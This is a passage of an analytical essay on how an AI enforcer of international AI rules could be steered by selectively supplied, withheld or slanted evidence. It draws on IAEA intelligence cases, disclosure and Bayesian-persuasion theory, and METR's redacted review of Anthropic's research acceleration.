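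Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, explain why governments hesitate to share evidence of a rival's violation. A government may gain by exposing the violation, but doing so can teach the rival how to avoid being watched. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to have the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. Carnegie and Carson use the term "disclosure dilemma" for this choice between helping to prove a case and protecting a source.

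A government could remove the sensitive details and share only its conclusion. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson argue that this rarely works, because an audience that doubts a biased source needs the details to be convinced. Without them, the government could claim the same thing whether or not it was true. Their solution is for the international organisation to receive the raw intelligence in confidence, have its own experts vet it, and publish only what they conclude. Almost half of the international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for handling sensitive information.

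In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea on the IAEA, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The first result is consistent with fear of exposure having held states back. The second is harder to interpret because the IAEA's reforms followed the end of the Cold War and the shock over Iraq, both of which could have changed states' behaviour without the reforms. The number of suspected facilities also depends partly on what governments choose to report. Still, the findings are some of the best available evidence that an enforcer would receive more information if it could keep secrets.

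By the logic of costly signalling, confidentiality probably removes one reason to believe a report. A report that puts a valuable source at risk is more credible, because few governments would run that risk to spread a falsehood. Removing the risk makes both true and false reports easier to submit, so the agency has to rely more on its own vetting.

Vetting doesn't help with reports that never arrive. Carnegie and Carson write that governments can turn the supply of intelligence "on and off to shape who and what gets scrutinized", so an agency may have plenty of evidence about some countries and little about others. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a short review of the book, summarises their account of the IAEA, in which the United States shares more intelligence with the agency than any other country does. This has increased scrutiny of states that are not US allies, such as Iran, while allies such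 as Pakistan receive less.

Pakistan is an imperfect comparison with Iran because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA has much weaker inspection rights there regardless of what the United States shares. The evidence is better on what American officials chose to withhold. In 1978 they had clear indications that Pakistan had misled them about a secret weapons programme, and they kept this to themselves even though they recognised that publishing it would help other countries act against the programme.

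Governments also stay silent for reasons other than favouring an ally. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, uses declassified documents to study when American leaders revealed nuclear violations. To protect the treaty system, leaders hid violations when they believed that a country's progress was irreversible and that news of it would lead other countries to break the rules. In other cases they shared what they knew to reassure other states and organise punishment. An enforcer would still have lacked the evidence that leaders hid.

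Selective reporting can steer an enforcer even when it discounts every exaggeration correctly. Suppose an enforcer can investigate ten tips a year, and two countries have ten hidden violations each. If the main supplier of intelligence reports only on the second country, every investigation may find a real violation, but the enforcer will never investigate the first country. Outsiders might not notice the pattern. Carnegie and Carson point out that other states usually can't see who has disclosed what, let alone what someone has withheld, so an organisation can keep its reputation for neutrality while receiving one-sided evidence. An AI enforcer with a reputation for being incorruptible could keep that reputation especially easily.

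### The "alleged studies" on Iran

The most disputed intelligence in the IAEA's history is a set of documents about Iranian work on nuclear weapons, usually called the "alleged studies". In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the agency from 2001 to 2006, sets out the reasons for doubting them.

The first reason to doubt the documents is their source. Jenkins cites a book by Gareth Porter, in which a former German foreign ministry official says that German intelligence got the documents in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exile group hostile to the Iranian government. Nobody ever showed Iran the full set. Jenkins says the documents also contain factual errors and anomalies that nobody has explained satisfactorily. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general at the time, initially doubted that they were authentic.

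Jenkins also found the timing suspicious. In autumn 2007 ElBaradei was close to resolving the agency's last open questions about Iran, which would have deprived the United States, Britain, France and Israel of a source of pressure. By early 2008, after new information had apparently corroborated them, the documents became the basis of a case about a "possible military dimension" to Iran's programme. In November 2011 they formed the core of an IAEA assessment that helped persuade European governments to adopt harsh sanctions. Jenkins acknowledges that there is no proof of fabrication. The argument from motive is also weaker than the argument from the documents' origin, because governments that feared an Iranian bomb would have wanted to hand over true evidence just as urgently.

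Others found the intelligence convincing. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei, judged it authentic and published the agency's findings. Hibbs wrote in 2012 that there was already plenty of evidence of Iranian weapons-related work since the late 1980s.

Stronger support came after Israeli agents seized part of an Iranian nuclear archive in 2018. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2021) reviewed a selection of the material and concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test, and that the programme had made more technical progress than outsiders had realised. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive*, much of the archive adds detail to what IAEA reports and American intelligence estimates had already made public.

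This evidence also came through an interested government, Israel, which controlled which documents outsiders saw. Heinonen's *What We Have Learned from the Iran Nuclear Archive* describes a haul of 50,000 pages and more than a hundred DVDs, thought to be only about a fifth of what the warehouse held. The rest might have changed some details. But forging so much consistent technical material would be far harder than forging a few papers, so the archive makes it much more likely that Iran had a weapons programme.

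That doesn't authenticate every document from 2004, since someone could have forged a paper about a real programme. Even then, the agency's central conclusion would not count as informational capture, because the agency would apparently have reached it with full information too. The doubts matter more for particular claims, such as how far the work had gone and when it stopped.

People can also trust a source too much on one question because it was right about another. When Israel attacked Iran in 2025, its officials said they had evidence of recent, concrete progress towards a bomb, including work on a uranium metal core. The Cipher Brief contrasts this with the broad view of American intelligence agencies, the IAEA and many independent analysts that Iran had not yet moved to build a weapon. The archive is good evidence about decisions Iran made in the 1990s, but it can't show what Iranian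 scientists were doing in 2025.

Counting independent sources is also difficult. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* notes that the IAEA's published reports on Iran's earlier weapons research drew partly on intelligence from Israel and other countries. If an enforcer read an Israeli dossier about that research and then treated an IAEA report as independent confirmation, it might be counting the same evidence twice.

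### Checking tips on the ground in Iraq

Some tips can be checked once somebody can visit the place they describe. In November 2002, UN inspectors returned to Iraq after nearly four years away. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and a separate commission under Hans Blix handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The United States and other governments, some of which were preparing for war, gave the inspectors intelligence about suspected weapons activity.

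The inspectors checked the allegations they could. One was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, supported partly by letters between officials. IAEA staff compared the letters' form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the letters were fake. Another allegation was that Iraq had sought high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After field investigations and a study of Iraqi documents, the agency found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. ElBaradei reported both findings to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. Hibbs recounts that ElBaradei had concluded that the intelligence about a revived nuclear programme was not genuine.

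Blix's teams also visited sites that intelligence agencies had suggested. Blix said later that year that they had found something at only three of these sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. The invasion began on 20 March 2003 anyway. The American-led group that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles of such weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

The inspectors therefore resisted misleading intelligence from powerful governments, at least on the claims they could examine, but they had no authority to decide what happened next. An AI enforcer would have that authority, so similar checks could make more difference, provided it had people or machines that could go and look.

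A search that finds nothing is only partial evidence of innocence. Suppose searchers have a 70% chance of finding weapons hidden at a site. If the probability of hidden weapons there was one half before the search, finding nothing lowers it to about 23%. The accuser can reply that Iraq moved the weapons the night before, which may well explain a single failure. But repeated failures should lower the enforcer's confidence in the source as well as in the particular tip.

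Some claims about AI would be harder to check than claims about tubes. Inspectors could visit a building and see whether it held thousands of undeclared chips. They would have more trouble checking a report that engineers had run a forbidden training job there last month and then deleted the logs. If someone reported that a laboratory planned to break the rules next month, there might be nothing on site to inspect.

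### Protecting sources and letting the accused reply

An enforcer could avoid some of these difficulties by refusing all intelligence from governments, but it would miss a great deal. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. The agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit sites and can confirm or disprove an allegation there. Sharing intelligence carries risks for both, but Acton considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements and thinks it should become more common and less controversial. Before 1991, inspectors who concentrated on declared sites missed Iraq's hidden programme, which supports this view.

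Much of the controversy is about what the accused state gets to see. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, two former IAEA officials whom Jenkins quotes, say that governments usually deliver intelligence to the agency by handing it to a senior official or an assistant, or by giving a closed briefing in their own embassy. The agency has no established process for sharing it with the accused state or with its own Board of Governors, and no transparent process for confirming that it is authentic.

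Rauf and Kelley would prefer procedures closer to those in the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Under both treaties, a state takes its accusation and evidence to the organisation's head, who passes them to a council of member states. The accuser makes its case there and the accused can answer. The council can then block an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, or authorise one under the test ban. Russia's governor at the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, similarly said in 2014 that if the agency used information its own inspectors had not collected, it should disclose the origin and defend the information's credibility in open discussion.

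Russia had its own reasons. Hibbs reports that Moscow worried that bad information could give cover for American interference where Russia had allies and interests. The proposal still has merit. An accused laboratory may hold the only document that explains a suspicious purchase, and in the earlier example one such document was enough to prevent an intervention. But the laboratory won't know to produce it unless it is told which purchase raised suspicion.

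But governments will often withhold evidence if they expect the accused to see it, for the reasons that Carnegie and Carson give. They may also make the evidence less detailed before handing it over. Hibbs notes that governments degrade photographs of suspicious sites before giving them to the IAEA, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate. Protecting sources can therefore make it harder for the agency to check the evidence, as well as for the accused to answer it.

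Rauf and Kelley say that the IAEA can't give intelligence agencies feedback on whether their information was right. If it did, a government could submit a doubtful report just to find out what the inspectors knew. But without feedback, an honest agency may keep trusting a bad informant.

An AI enforcer might ease part of this conflict. Governments might share more intelligence if they trusted the AI not to leak it, and the AI could examine the raw material without any person seeing it. The system would need extremely good security, because a single breach could expose the secrets of every country that had shared intelligence with it. The accused still couldn't answer evidence they hadn't seen.

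A more promising approach is to treat secret intelligence as a lead. Carnegie and Carson describe how an organisation with its own monitoring powers can use a confidential tip to decide where to inspect, and then share what its inspectors find without revealing the tip or its source. The accused can reply to the new evidence. However, the supplier of the tips still influences where the inspectors go.

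This approach also takes time. Suppose a government reports that a banned training run will finish in ten days, refuses to explain how it knows, and names a site that inspectors can't reach for two weeks. The enforcer then has to decide whether to act with only the warning as evidence.

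## True evidence, selectively supplied

Many of these problems don't arise when a source can back up its warning with proof. Economists call evidence verifiable if a source can withhold it but can't fake it, as with a meter reading that carries a secure digital signature. Accepting only verifiable evidence would protect an enforcer from lies, but a source might still supply only the evidence that suited it.

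### How silence can force disclosure

In theory, the enforcer can get the evidence a group withholds by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that a buyer can make a seller reveal a product's quality in the same way, a process called unraveling.

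Suppose every laboratory has a tamper-proof meter showing whether it used 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of computing last month, and each amount is equally common. The legal limit is 4, so a fifth of laboratories exceed it, matching the earlier prior of 0.2. Each laboratory wants the enforcer to think it used as little as possible, and can either show its reading or say nothing.

If the enforcer assumed that silent laboratories were average, it would estimate their usage at 3. Laboratories with readings of 1 or 2 would then show them. The remaining readings of 3, 4 and 5 average 4, so laboratories at 3 would do better to show theirs too. Silence would then mean 4 or 5, an average of 4.5, so laboratories at 4 would follow. Only laboratories at 5 would have nothing to gain from showing their readings, so the enforcer could infer a reading of 5 from silence. It needs no power to search anyone, as long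 as it draws the right conclusion when a laboratory stays silent.

This works only under fairly demanding conditions. The enforcer must know that the reading exists, and the laboratory must have no innocent reason to keep it private. The enforcer must also be sceptical, and laboratories must expect it to be.

The enforcer also has to know which way the source wants to push the decision. Suppose a government has satellite pictures of a neighbour's data centre and doesn't share them. If the neighbour is a rival, the pictures may show that it is innocent, but if the neighbour is an ally, they may show that it is guilty. The enforcer can't usefully "assume the worst" about the missing pictures unless it knows which of these the government would want to hide.

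### Evidence that may not exist

When a laboratory reports no reading, an enforcer may not know whether the laboratory is withholding one or its meter broke. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed this problem for company managers who may or may not have learned something about their firm's value. If investors can't tell which managers have news, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news by staying silent.

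Suppose half of the meters have failed at random. Out of every 100 laboratories, 50 have no reading, and their average usage is 3. Laboratories with readings of 1, 2 or 3 show them, but the 20 with readings of 4 or 5 stay silent. The average usage of all 70 silent laboratories is

(50 × 3 + 20 × 4.5) / 70 ≈ 3.43

A laboratory at 4 therefore looks better if it says nothing, and the unraveling stops there. Twenty of the 70 silent laboratories are in breach, so silence raises the probability of a breach only from 0.2 to 0.29.

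More reliable meters help, but perhaps less than one would hope. If only 10% fail, laboratories at 4 show their readings too. The silent group shrinks to 28, of which 20 are in breach, so the probability that a silent laboratory is in breach is 0.71, still below the action threshold of 0.8. With no other evidence, the enforcer would leave every violator alone, even though 90% of them had a reading that would prove the violation. If it acted against all 28 anyway, eight of them would be innocent laboratories whose meters had broken.

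When every violator stays silent, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 divided by the share of innocent laboratories that are silent. The enforcer needs a ratio of 16, so silence is enough only if at most one innocent laboratory in 16 lacks a reading or withholds one. Violators would also have an incentive to make their own meters fail.

### Withholding for a good reason

Sometimes everyone knows the evidence exists, and its owner has a respectable reason for keeping it private. In a case from November 2026, the AI company Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the material, which included records of training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts, and interviews with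 staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For example, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

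That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research would help its competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI development might not want it published either. But the reason applies equally to evidence that makes Anthropic look responsible and evidence that makes it look reckless, so readers can't infer much from the redactions. In the running example, if every guilty laboratory and half of the innocent ones would redact the same page, the redaction raises the probability of a breach only from 0.2 to 0.33.

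METR made the gaps easier to interpret by keeping the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where explicitly noted.

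The redactions do not seem to have biased METR's conclusions in Anthropic's favour. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and some were awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

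The risk report Anthropic published in August is a better example of how a true statement can leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the public version, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3. None of this shows that anyone chose the wording to mislead.

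People who accept METR's conclusions have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

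Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that he recognised the case against publishing commercially sensitive material, but that this did not rule out sharing it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

An AI enforcer's position would be more like the committee's than the public's. If it had a strong record of keeping secrets, fewer innocent laboratories would withhold evidence, so silence would be more incriminating.

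### One alarm from twenty tests

In the cases so far, the enforcer has at least known what kind of evidence might be missing. It is worse off if it doesn't know how many times a source looked for evidence.

Suppose a rival government can test a laboratory from a distance, perhaps by analysing heat from its data centre. The test raises an alarm in 80% of real breaches and 5% of innocent cases. The government sends the enforcer one genuine alarm. If the enforcer assumes the government ran only one test, the alarm has the required likelihood ratio of 16, so the probability of a breach rises from 0.2 to 0.80 and the enforcer intervenes.

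In fact, the government ran 20 independent tests and would have submitted an alarm if any of them had produced one. For a guilty laboratory, at least one alarm is almost certain. For an innocent laboratory, the probability is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The correct likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.64, or 1.56. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.39, a probability of about 0.28. By testing repeatedly, the government has also raised an innocent laboratory's risk of wrongful intervention from 5% to 64% without fabricating any evidence.

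| Tests the rival ran | Chance of at least one alarm if the laboratory is innocent | Correct probability of a breach, given one submitted alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.28 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.21 |

Just one extra test is enough to bring the correct probability below the threshold.

The figure of 0.28 is based on the assumption that the government would send a single alarm however many it had. But the government may know much more. Twenty tests should produce about 16 alarms if the laboratory is guilty and one if it is innocent. If the other 19 tests found nothing, the full record practically proves that the laboratory is innocent. The enforcer would not have intervened if it had seen the full record, so this is a clear case of informational capture.

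An enforcer that knew about all 20 tests could use the logic of unraveling. Since the government was free to submit every alarm but sent only one, the enforcer would suspect that there weren't any others. But the enforcer would have to know the number of tests, which the government has a strong incentive to hide.

An enforcer that suspects selective reporting but doesn't know how many tests a source ran can hurt honest sources. Suppose it thinks the government is equally likely to have run one test or 20. A submitted alarm then raises the probability of a breach only to 0.39. A government that ran only one test can't easily prove that it withheld no others, unless sources have to declare tests before running them, for example through compulsory registration.

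### When a selected sample is better than a random one

Selected evidence can be more useful than random evidence. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of results drawn at random. For some kinds of data, a decision-maker who understands the selection is always better off with the highest results.

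Suppose a sensor measures a laboratory's computing power with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 unit, so a single random reading is typically off by about 1. If a rival takes 20 readings and submits only the highest, it will be 1.87 units too high on average, but it will vary less than a single random reading would. An enforcer that knows about the selection can subtract 1.87, leaving a typical error of about 0.53. Having all 20 readings would be better still, because their average has a typical error of 0.22.

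The effect of selection depends on the shape of the errors. If the sensor is usually close but occasionally overshoots by a lot, the highest reading is likely to be one of the overshoots. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, selecting the highest of 20 readings increases the typical error from 1 to about 1.26, even after the enforcer corrects for the average overshoot. Di Tillio and colleagues' general condition depends on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of that value or less.

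The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives everyday versions of the question, such as whether an examiner should choose questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. The examiner learns a lot if the candidate can't answer even a favourite question.

An enforcer therefore shouldn't throw out evidence just because an interested party selected it. But the advantage depends on knowing how many results the source had and how it chose among them. An enforcer that mistook the rival's highest reading for a random one would overestimate the laboratory's computing power by nearly two units.

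### How people read selected evidence

Selection neglect means treating a selected result as if it were random. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) looked for it in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed what it was, and the first player benefited from higher guesses.

According to the theory of unraveling, players should disclose nearly all their information. Instead, they revealed what was favourable and withheld what was unfavourable, and many of those guessing were not sceptical enough about silence. Players with unfavourable information seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the others to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate.

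The guessers made their mistakes "in the absence of repeated feedback", which suggests that people might learn to be more suspicious if they regularly found out what others had hidden. Enforcers would struggle to learn this way, because a withheld document may never come to light. The VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means, which is sensible advice for inspectors too.

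The experiment also doesn't show that people ignore selection completely. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, make this point about their own model, which assumes a reader who doesn't correct for selection at all. In one of their examples, a fifth of all observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. If one side presents only 9s and the other presents an equal number of 4s, the reader sees an average of 6.5. Real readers would probably arrive at an estimate between 5 and 6.5. None of this shows whether language models would do better.

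### Misleading policymakers with honest science

Small errors of this kind can add up when a source keeps supplying evidence for years. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models what historians have called the tobacco strategy. In December 1953, the heads of American tobacco companies decided to use science of their own to fight the evidence that smoking caused cancer. In 1954, their research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

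In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. They run honest trials, share the results with their colleagues, and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no trials and start out doubting the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only the results that happened to go against the new treatment.

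In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% confident that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse. Nobody had falsified a result, and the scientists had published everything.

The policymakers in this model apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result they receive, but they don't allow for the propagandist leaving out other results. They can also count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the overall pattern remained. The model is therefore good evidence of what can happen to a reader who ignores selection, but not of what would happen to an enforcer that corrected for it.

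Policymakers did better when they listened to more of the scientists and when the difference between the treatments was larger. They also did better when each trial was larger, because large trials seldom favor the worse treatment by chance. A propagandist who pays for new trials should therefore make them as small as possible.

Suppose a company can afford to test the new treatment on 1,000 patients. In a single large trial, the chance that fewer than half will benefit is below one in a thousand. But if the company runs 1,000 trials with one patient each, about 450 will show no benefit, and it can publish only those. No competent reader would accept one-patient trials, but selective publication also works with somewhat larger ones. An enforcer should be more suspicious of 30 small tests that all point the same way than of one large test, unless it knows that only 30 were run.

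More research can even make matters worse. If policymakers have time to listen to only ten scientists, adding another hundred doesn't help them, but it does give a propagandist more stray results to choose from. Independent tests of AI models could have the same effect if an enforcer read only a few of them directly and relied on lobbyists to tell it about the rest. However, if the propagandist can use only its own studies, more independent scientists clearly help.

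### Selection by funding

If an enforcer obtained every study that anyone has run, sources could no longer hide results, but they could still influence which studies exist. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) uses the history of medicine and a formal model to show that industry funding can bias a whole field without corrupting any individual researcher. This kind of bias requires only that researchers use different methods and that the profession rewards success.

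Their historical case is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some researchers thought it was enough to show that a drug suppressed the irregular beats, and drug companies could fund these researchers without asking them to change their minds. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

Something similar could happen with tests of dangerous abilities in AI models. Suppose ten teams test whether models can help people make biological weapons. Five give a model an hour for each task, and the other five give it a week and better tools. The one-hour teams tend to find less danger, but they sincerely believe their method is more realistic. At first every team completes one study a year, so the two methods produce equal numbers of studies.

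AI companies then give grants to the one-hour teams, so each can complete four studies a year. There are now 20 one-hour studies and five longer ones. An enforcer that reads all 25 will find that 80% of the literature uses the method the companies prefer, even though every researcher is honest and no result is missing from the record. The one-hour teams will also publish more and can train more students, who are likely to use the same method.

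Holman and Bruner argue that replacing company grants with independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In the example, a neutral funder that rewarded teams for their publication record would give most of its money to the one-hour teams, because the companies had already made them the most productive.

The enforcer could do better by examining how studies were done instead of counting them. If a model needs two days to work out a dangerous procedure, none of the 20 one-hour studies will show that it can.

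## Technical assessments designed and submitted by interested parties

An interest group that designs a test can decide what to measure, how long to test, and how strong a reading counts as an alarm. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that the group can gain from these choices even if it reports the results truthfully to a rational enforcer that knows exactly how the test works and why the group chose it. The title is their name for this kind of influence.

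### The prosecutor's investigation

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to get the verdict right and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so he convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses, but must by law report everything the investigation finds.

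Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating report then means the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts in 60% of cases while knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

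The judge has reasoned correctly throughout, but the investigation has not made the verdicts more accurate. The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. Acquitting everyone without an investigation would also have produced 70 correct verdicts.

### The most a designed test can achieve

The prosecutor can't do better than 60% because the judge's posterior probability of guilt, averaged over the possible test results, has to equal the prior. If the judge expected the test to raise that probability on average, the prior should have been higher.

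Let *q* be the share of cases in which the decision-maker acts. Then

prior = *q* × (average posterior when acting) + (1 − *q*) × (average posterior when not acting)

The first average must be at least the action threshold, and the second can't be below zero. The prior is therefore at least *q* times the threshold, which gives

*q* ≤ prior / threshold

For the prosecutor, the limit is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. In the running example, an accused laboratory has a 0.2 probability of being in breach, and the enforcer intervenes when it puts that probability at 0.8 or higher. A rival government that designs the test can therefore get the enforcer to intervene in at most 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% of cases.

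To reach that limit, the test must flag every violator, and a flag must be just convincing enough to make the enforcer intervene. A test that flags every violator and 6.25% of innocent laboratories meets both conditions. Out of 100 accused laboratories, it flags the 20 violators and 5 of the 80 innocent ones. The enforcer intervenes against all 25, so one fifth of the interventions are wrongful.

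The government might build such a test by controlling how its analysts describe their findings. Suppose the analysts can tell from satellite data exactly which laboratories broke the limit. The government could instruct them to report only whether a site is "consistent with a breach", and define the phrase broadly enough to cover one innocent site in 16. A disinterested tester would have reported the exact findings, and the enforcer would have correctly intervened in 20 cases. The five additional interventions, all at innocent sites, are informational capture relative to that baseline.

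A higher threshold limits how much the designer can steer the enforcer. The table shows the best test for a group that wants intervention, with the prior held at 0.2.

| Action threshold | Innocent laboratories the test flags | Interventions per 100 cases | Wrongful interventions per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 40 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 6.25% | 25 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 21.1 | 1.1 |
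| 0.99 | 0.25% | 20.2 | 0.2 |

Real instruments may not give the designer such fine control. The power reading from the earlier example, which appears in 80% of breaches and 5% of innocent cases, would lead to only 20 interventions per 100 cases, four of them wrongful. The limit still holds for a less accurate instrument, but the designer may be unable to reach it.

### Preventing action is easier

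The probability of a violation starts at 0.2, below the enforcer's threshold for intervening, so a laboratory that wants the enforcer to stand by only has to make sure that nobody runs an informative test. The probability then stays at 0.2, the enforcer never intervenes, and all 20 violators in every 100 cases go unpunished. The laboratory can therefore get its way every time, while a group that wants intervention can get it at most 25% of the time, even with an ideal test.

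A laboratory might refuse access or offer a test that nearly every model passes. The second approach may be more effective, because a long series of passed tests looks like scrutiny. But the enforcer learns nothing from a test that violators and innocent laboratories are equally likely to pass.

The two groups do equal damage by the enforcer's weights. Five wrongful interventions at a loss of 4 units each give a total loss of 20 units, and so do 20 missed breaches at a loss of 1 unit each. The enforcer would also lose 20 units if it had no evidence, so each group has removed the whole benefit of testing, though the first needed a carefully designed test to do it.

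The difference grows when tests cost money. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended their method to tests whose cost rises with the amount of uncertainty they are expected to remove. An accuser has to pay for a test that can raise the enforcer's probability estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, while a laboratory that wants no test spends nothing.

The advantage depends on the prior being below the threshold. If the enforcer instead acts at 0.1, it intervenes by default, so the laboratories need a test and the accuser can do nothing. The best test for the laboratories clears every innocent laboratory and just under 44% of violators, which leaves the probability of a breach among cleared laboratories slightly below 0.1. Violators then escape less than half the time instead of always. However, the enforcer would also intervene against any innocent laboratory that could not run the test.

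This argument is limited because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that neither side knows the truth before the test. A laboratory almost certainly knows whether it has exceeded a limit on training computation. An innocent one would therefore ask for a conclusive test, and a refusal would look suspicious, as silence does in the theory of unraveling. The assumption fits questions about a model's abilities better. A company that has never checked whether its model can help someone make a virus may not know, and it has no damaging result to withhold.

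### Why intelligence alone is not enough

A slanted test can steer even an intelligent enforcer that knows the test is slanted. The judge in the model already knows the prosecutor's motive and how often the investigation incriminates innocent people, and draws the correct conclusion from each report.

Intelligence does prevent worse outcomes. The enforcer that overrated a dossier in the earlier example would not have acted on it if it had known the dossier's true weight. Better reasoning therefore keeps the rival within the 25% limit, but to go lower the enforcer needs more evidence or a different rule for using it.

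Even a little more evidence can help the enforcer a lot. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an incriminating report leaves the judge exactly undecided, so the judge would benefit from any further information. Suppose the enforcer has its own rough check, which flags 80% of violators and 20% of innocent laboratories, and can run it after the rival's alarm. If the check finds nothing, the probability of a breach falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the enforcer does not act. Of the 25 laboratories that the rival's test flags, the enforcer would intervene against 16 violators and one innocent laboratory.

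A rival that knew about the check would design a different test. Its best choice would be a test that flags only 1.6% of innocent laboratories, because an alarm would then convince the enforcer even if the check found nothing. The enforcer would intervene in about 21 cases out of 100, and slightly more than one of those interventions would be wrongful. Wrongful interventions would fall by three quarters because the rival knew about the rough check, even though the check's result would never change a decision.

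The enforcer could also commit in advance to a stricter standard of proof. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a decision-maker can force the designer to run a fully revealing test by credibly threatening the designer's least favourite outcome whenever any doubt remains. An enforcer might announce that it will act on a rival's test only if the probability of a violation reaches 0.99, even though it would normally act at 0.8. According to the table, the rival would then do best with a test that causes 0.2 wrongful interventions per 100 cases instead of 5. This depends more on commitment than on intelligence, and an AI enforcer with fixed, published rules might be better at it than a human official who could reconsider under pressure. However, a sufficiently accurate test may not exist. If the power reading were the best available, the enforcer would have to ignore it and let every violator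 go.

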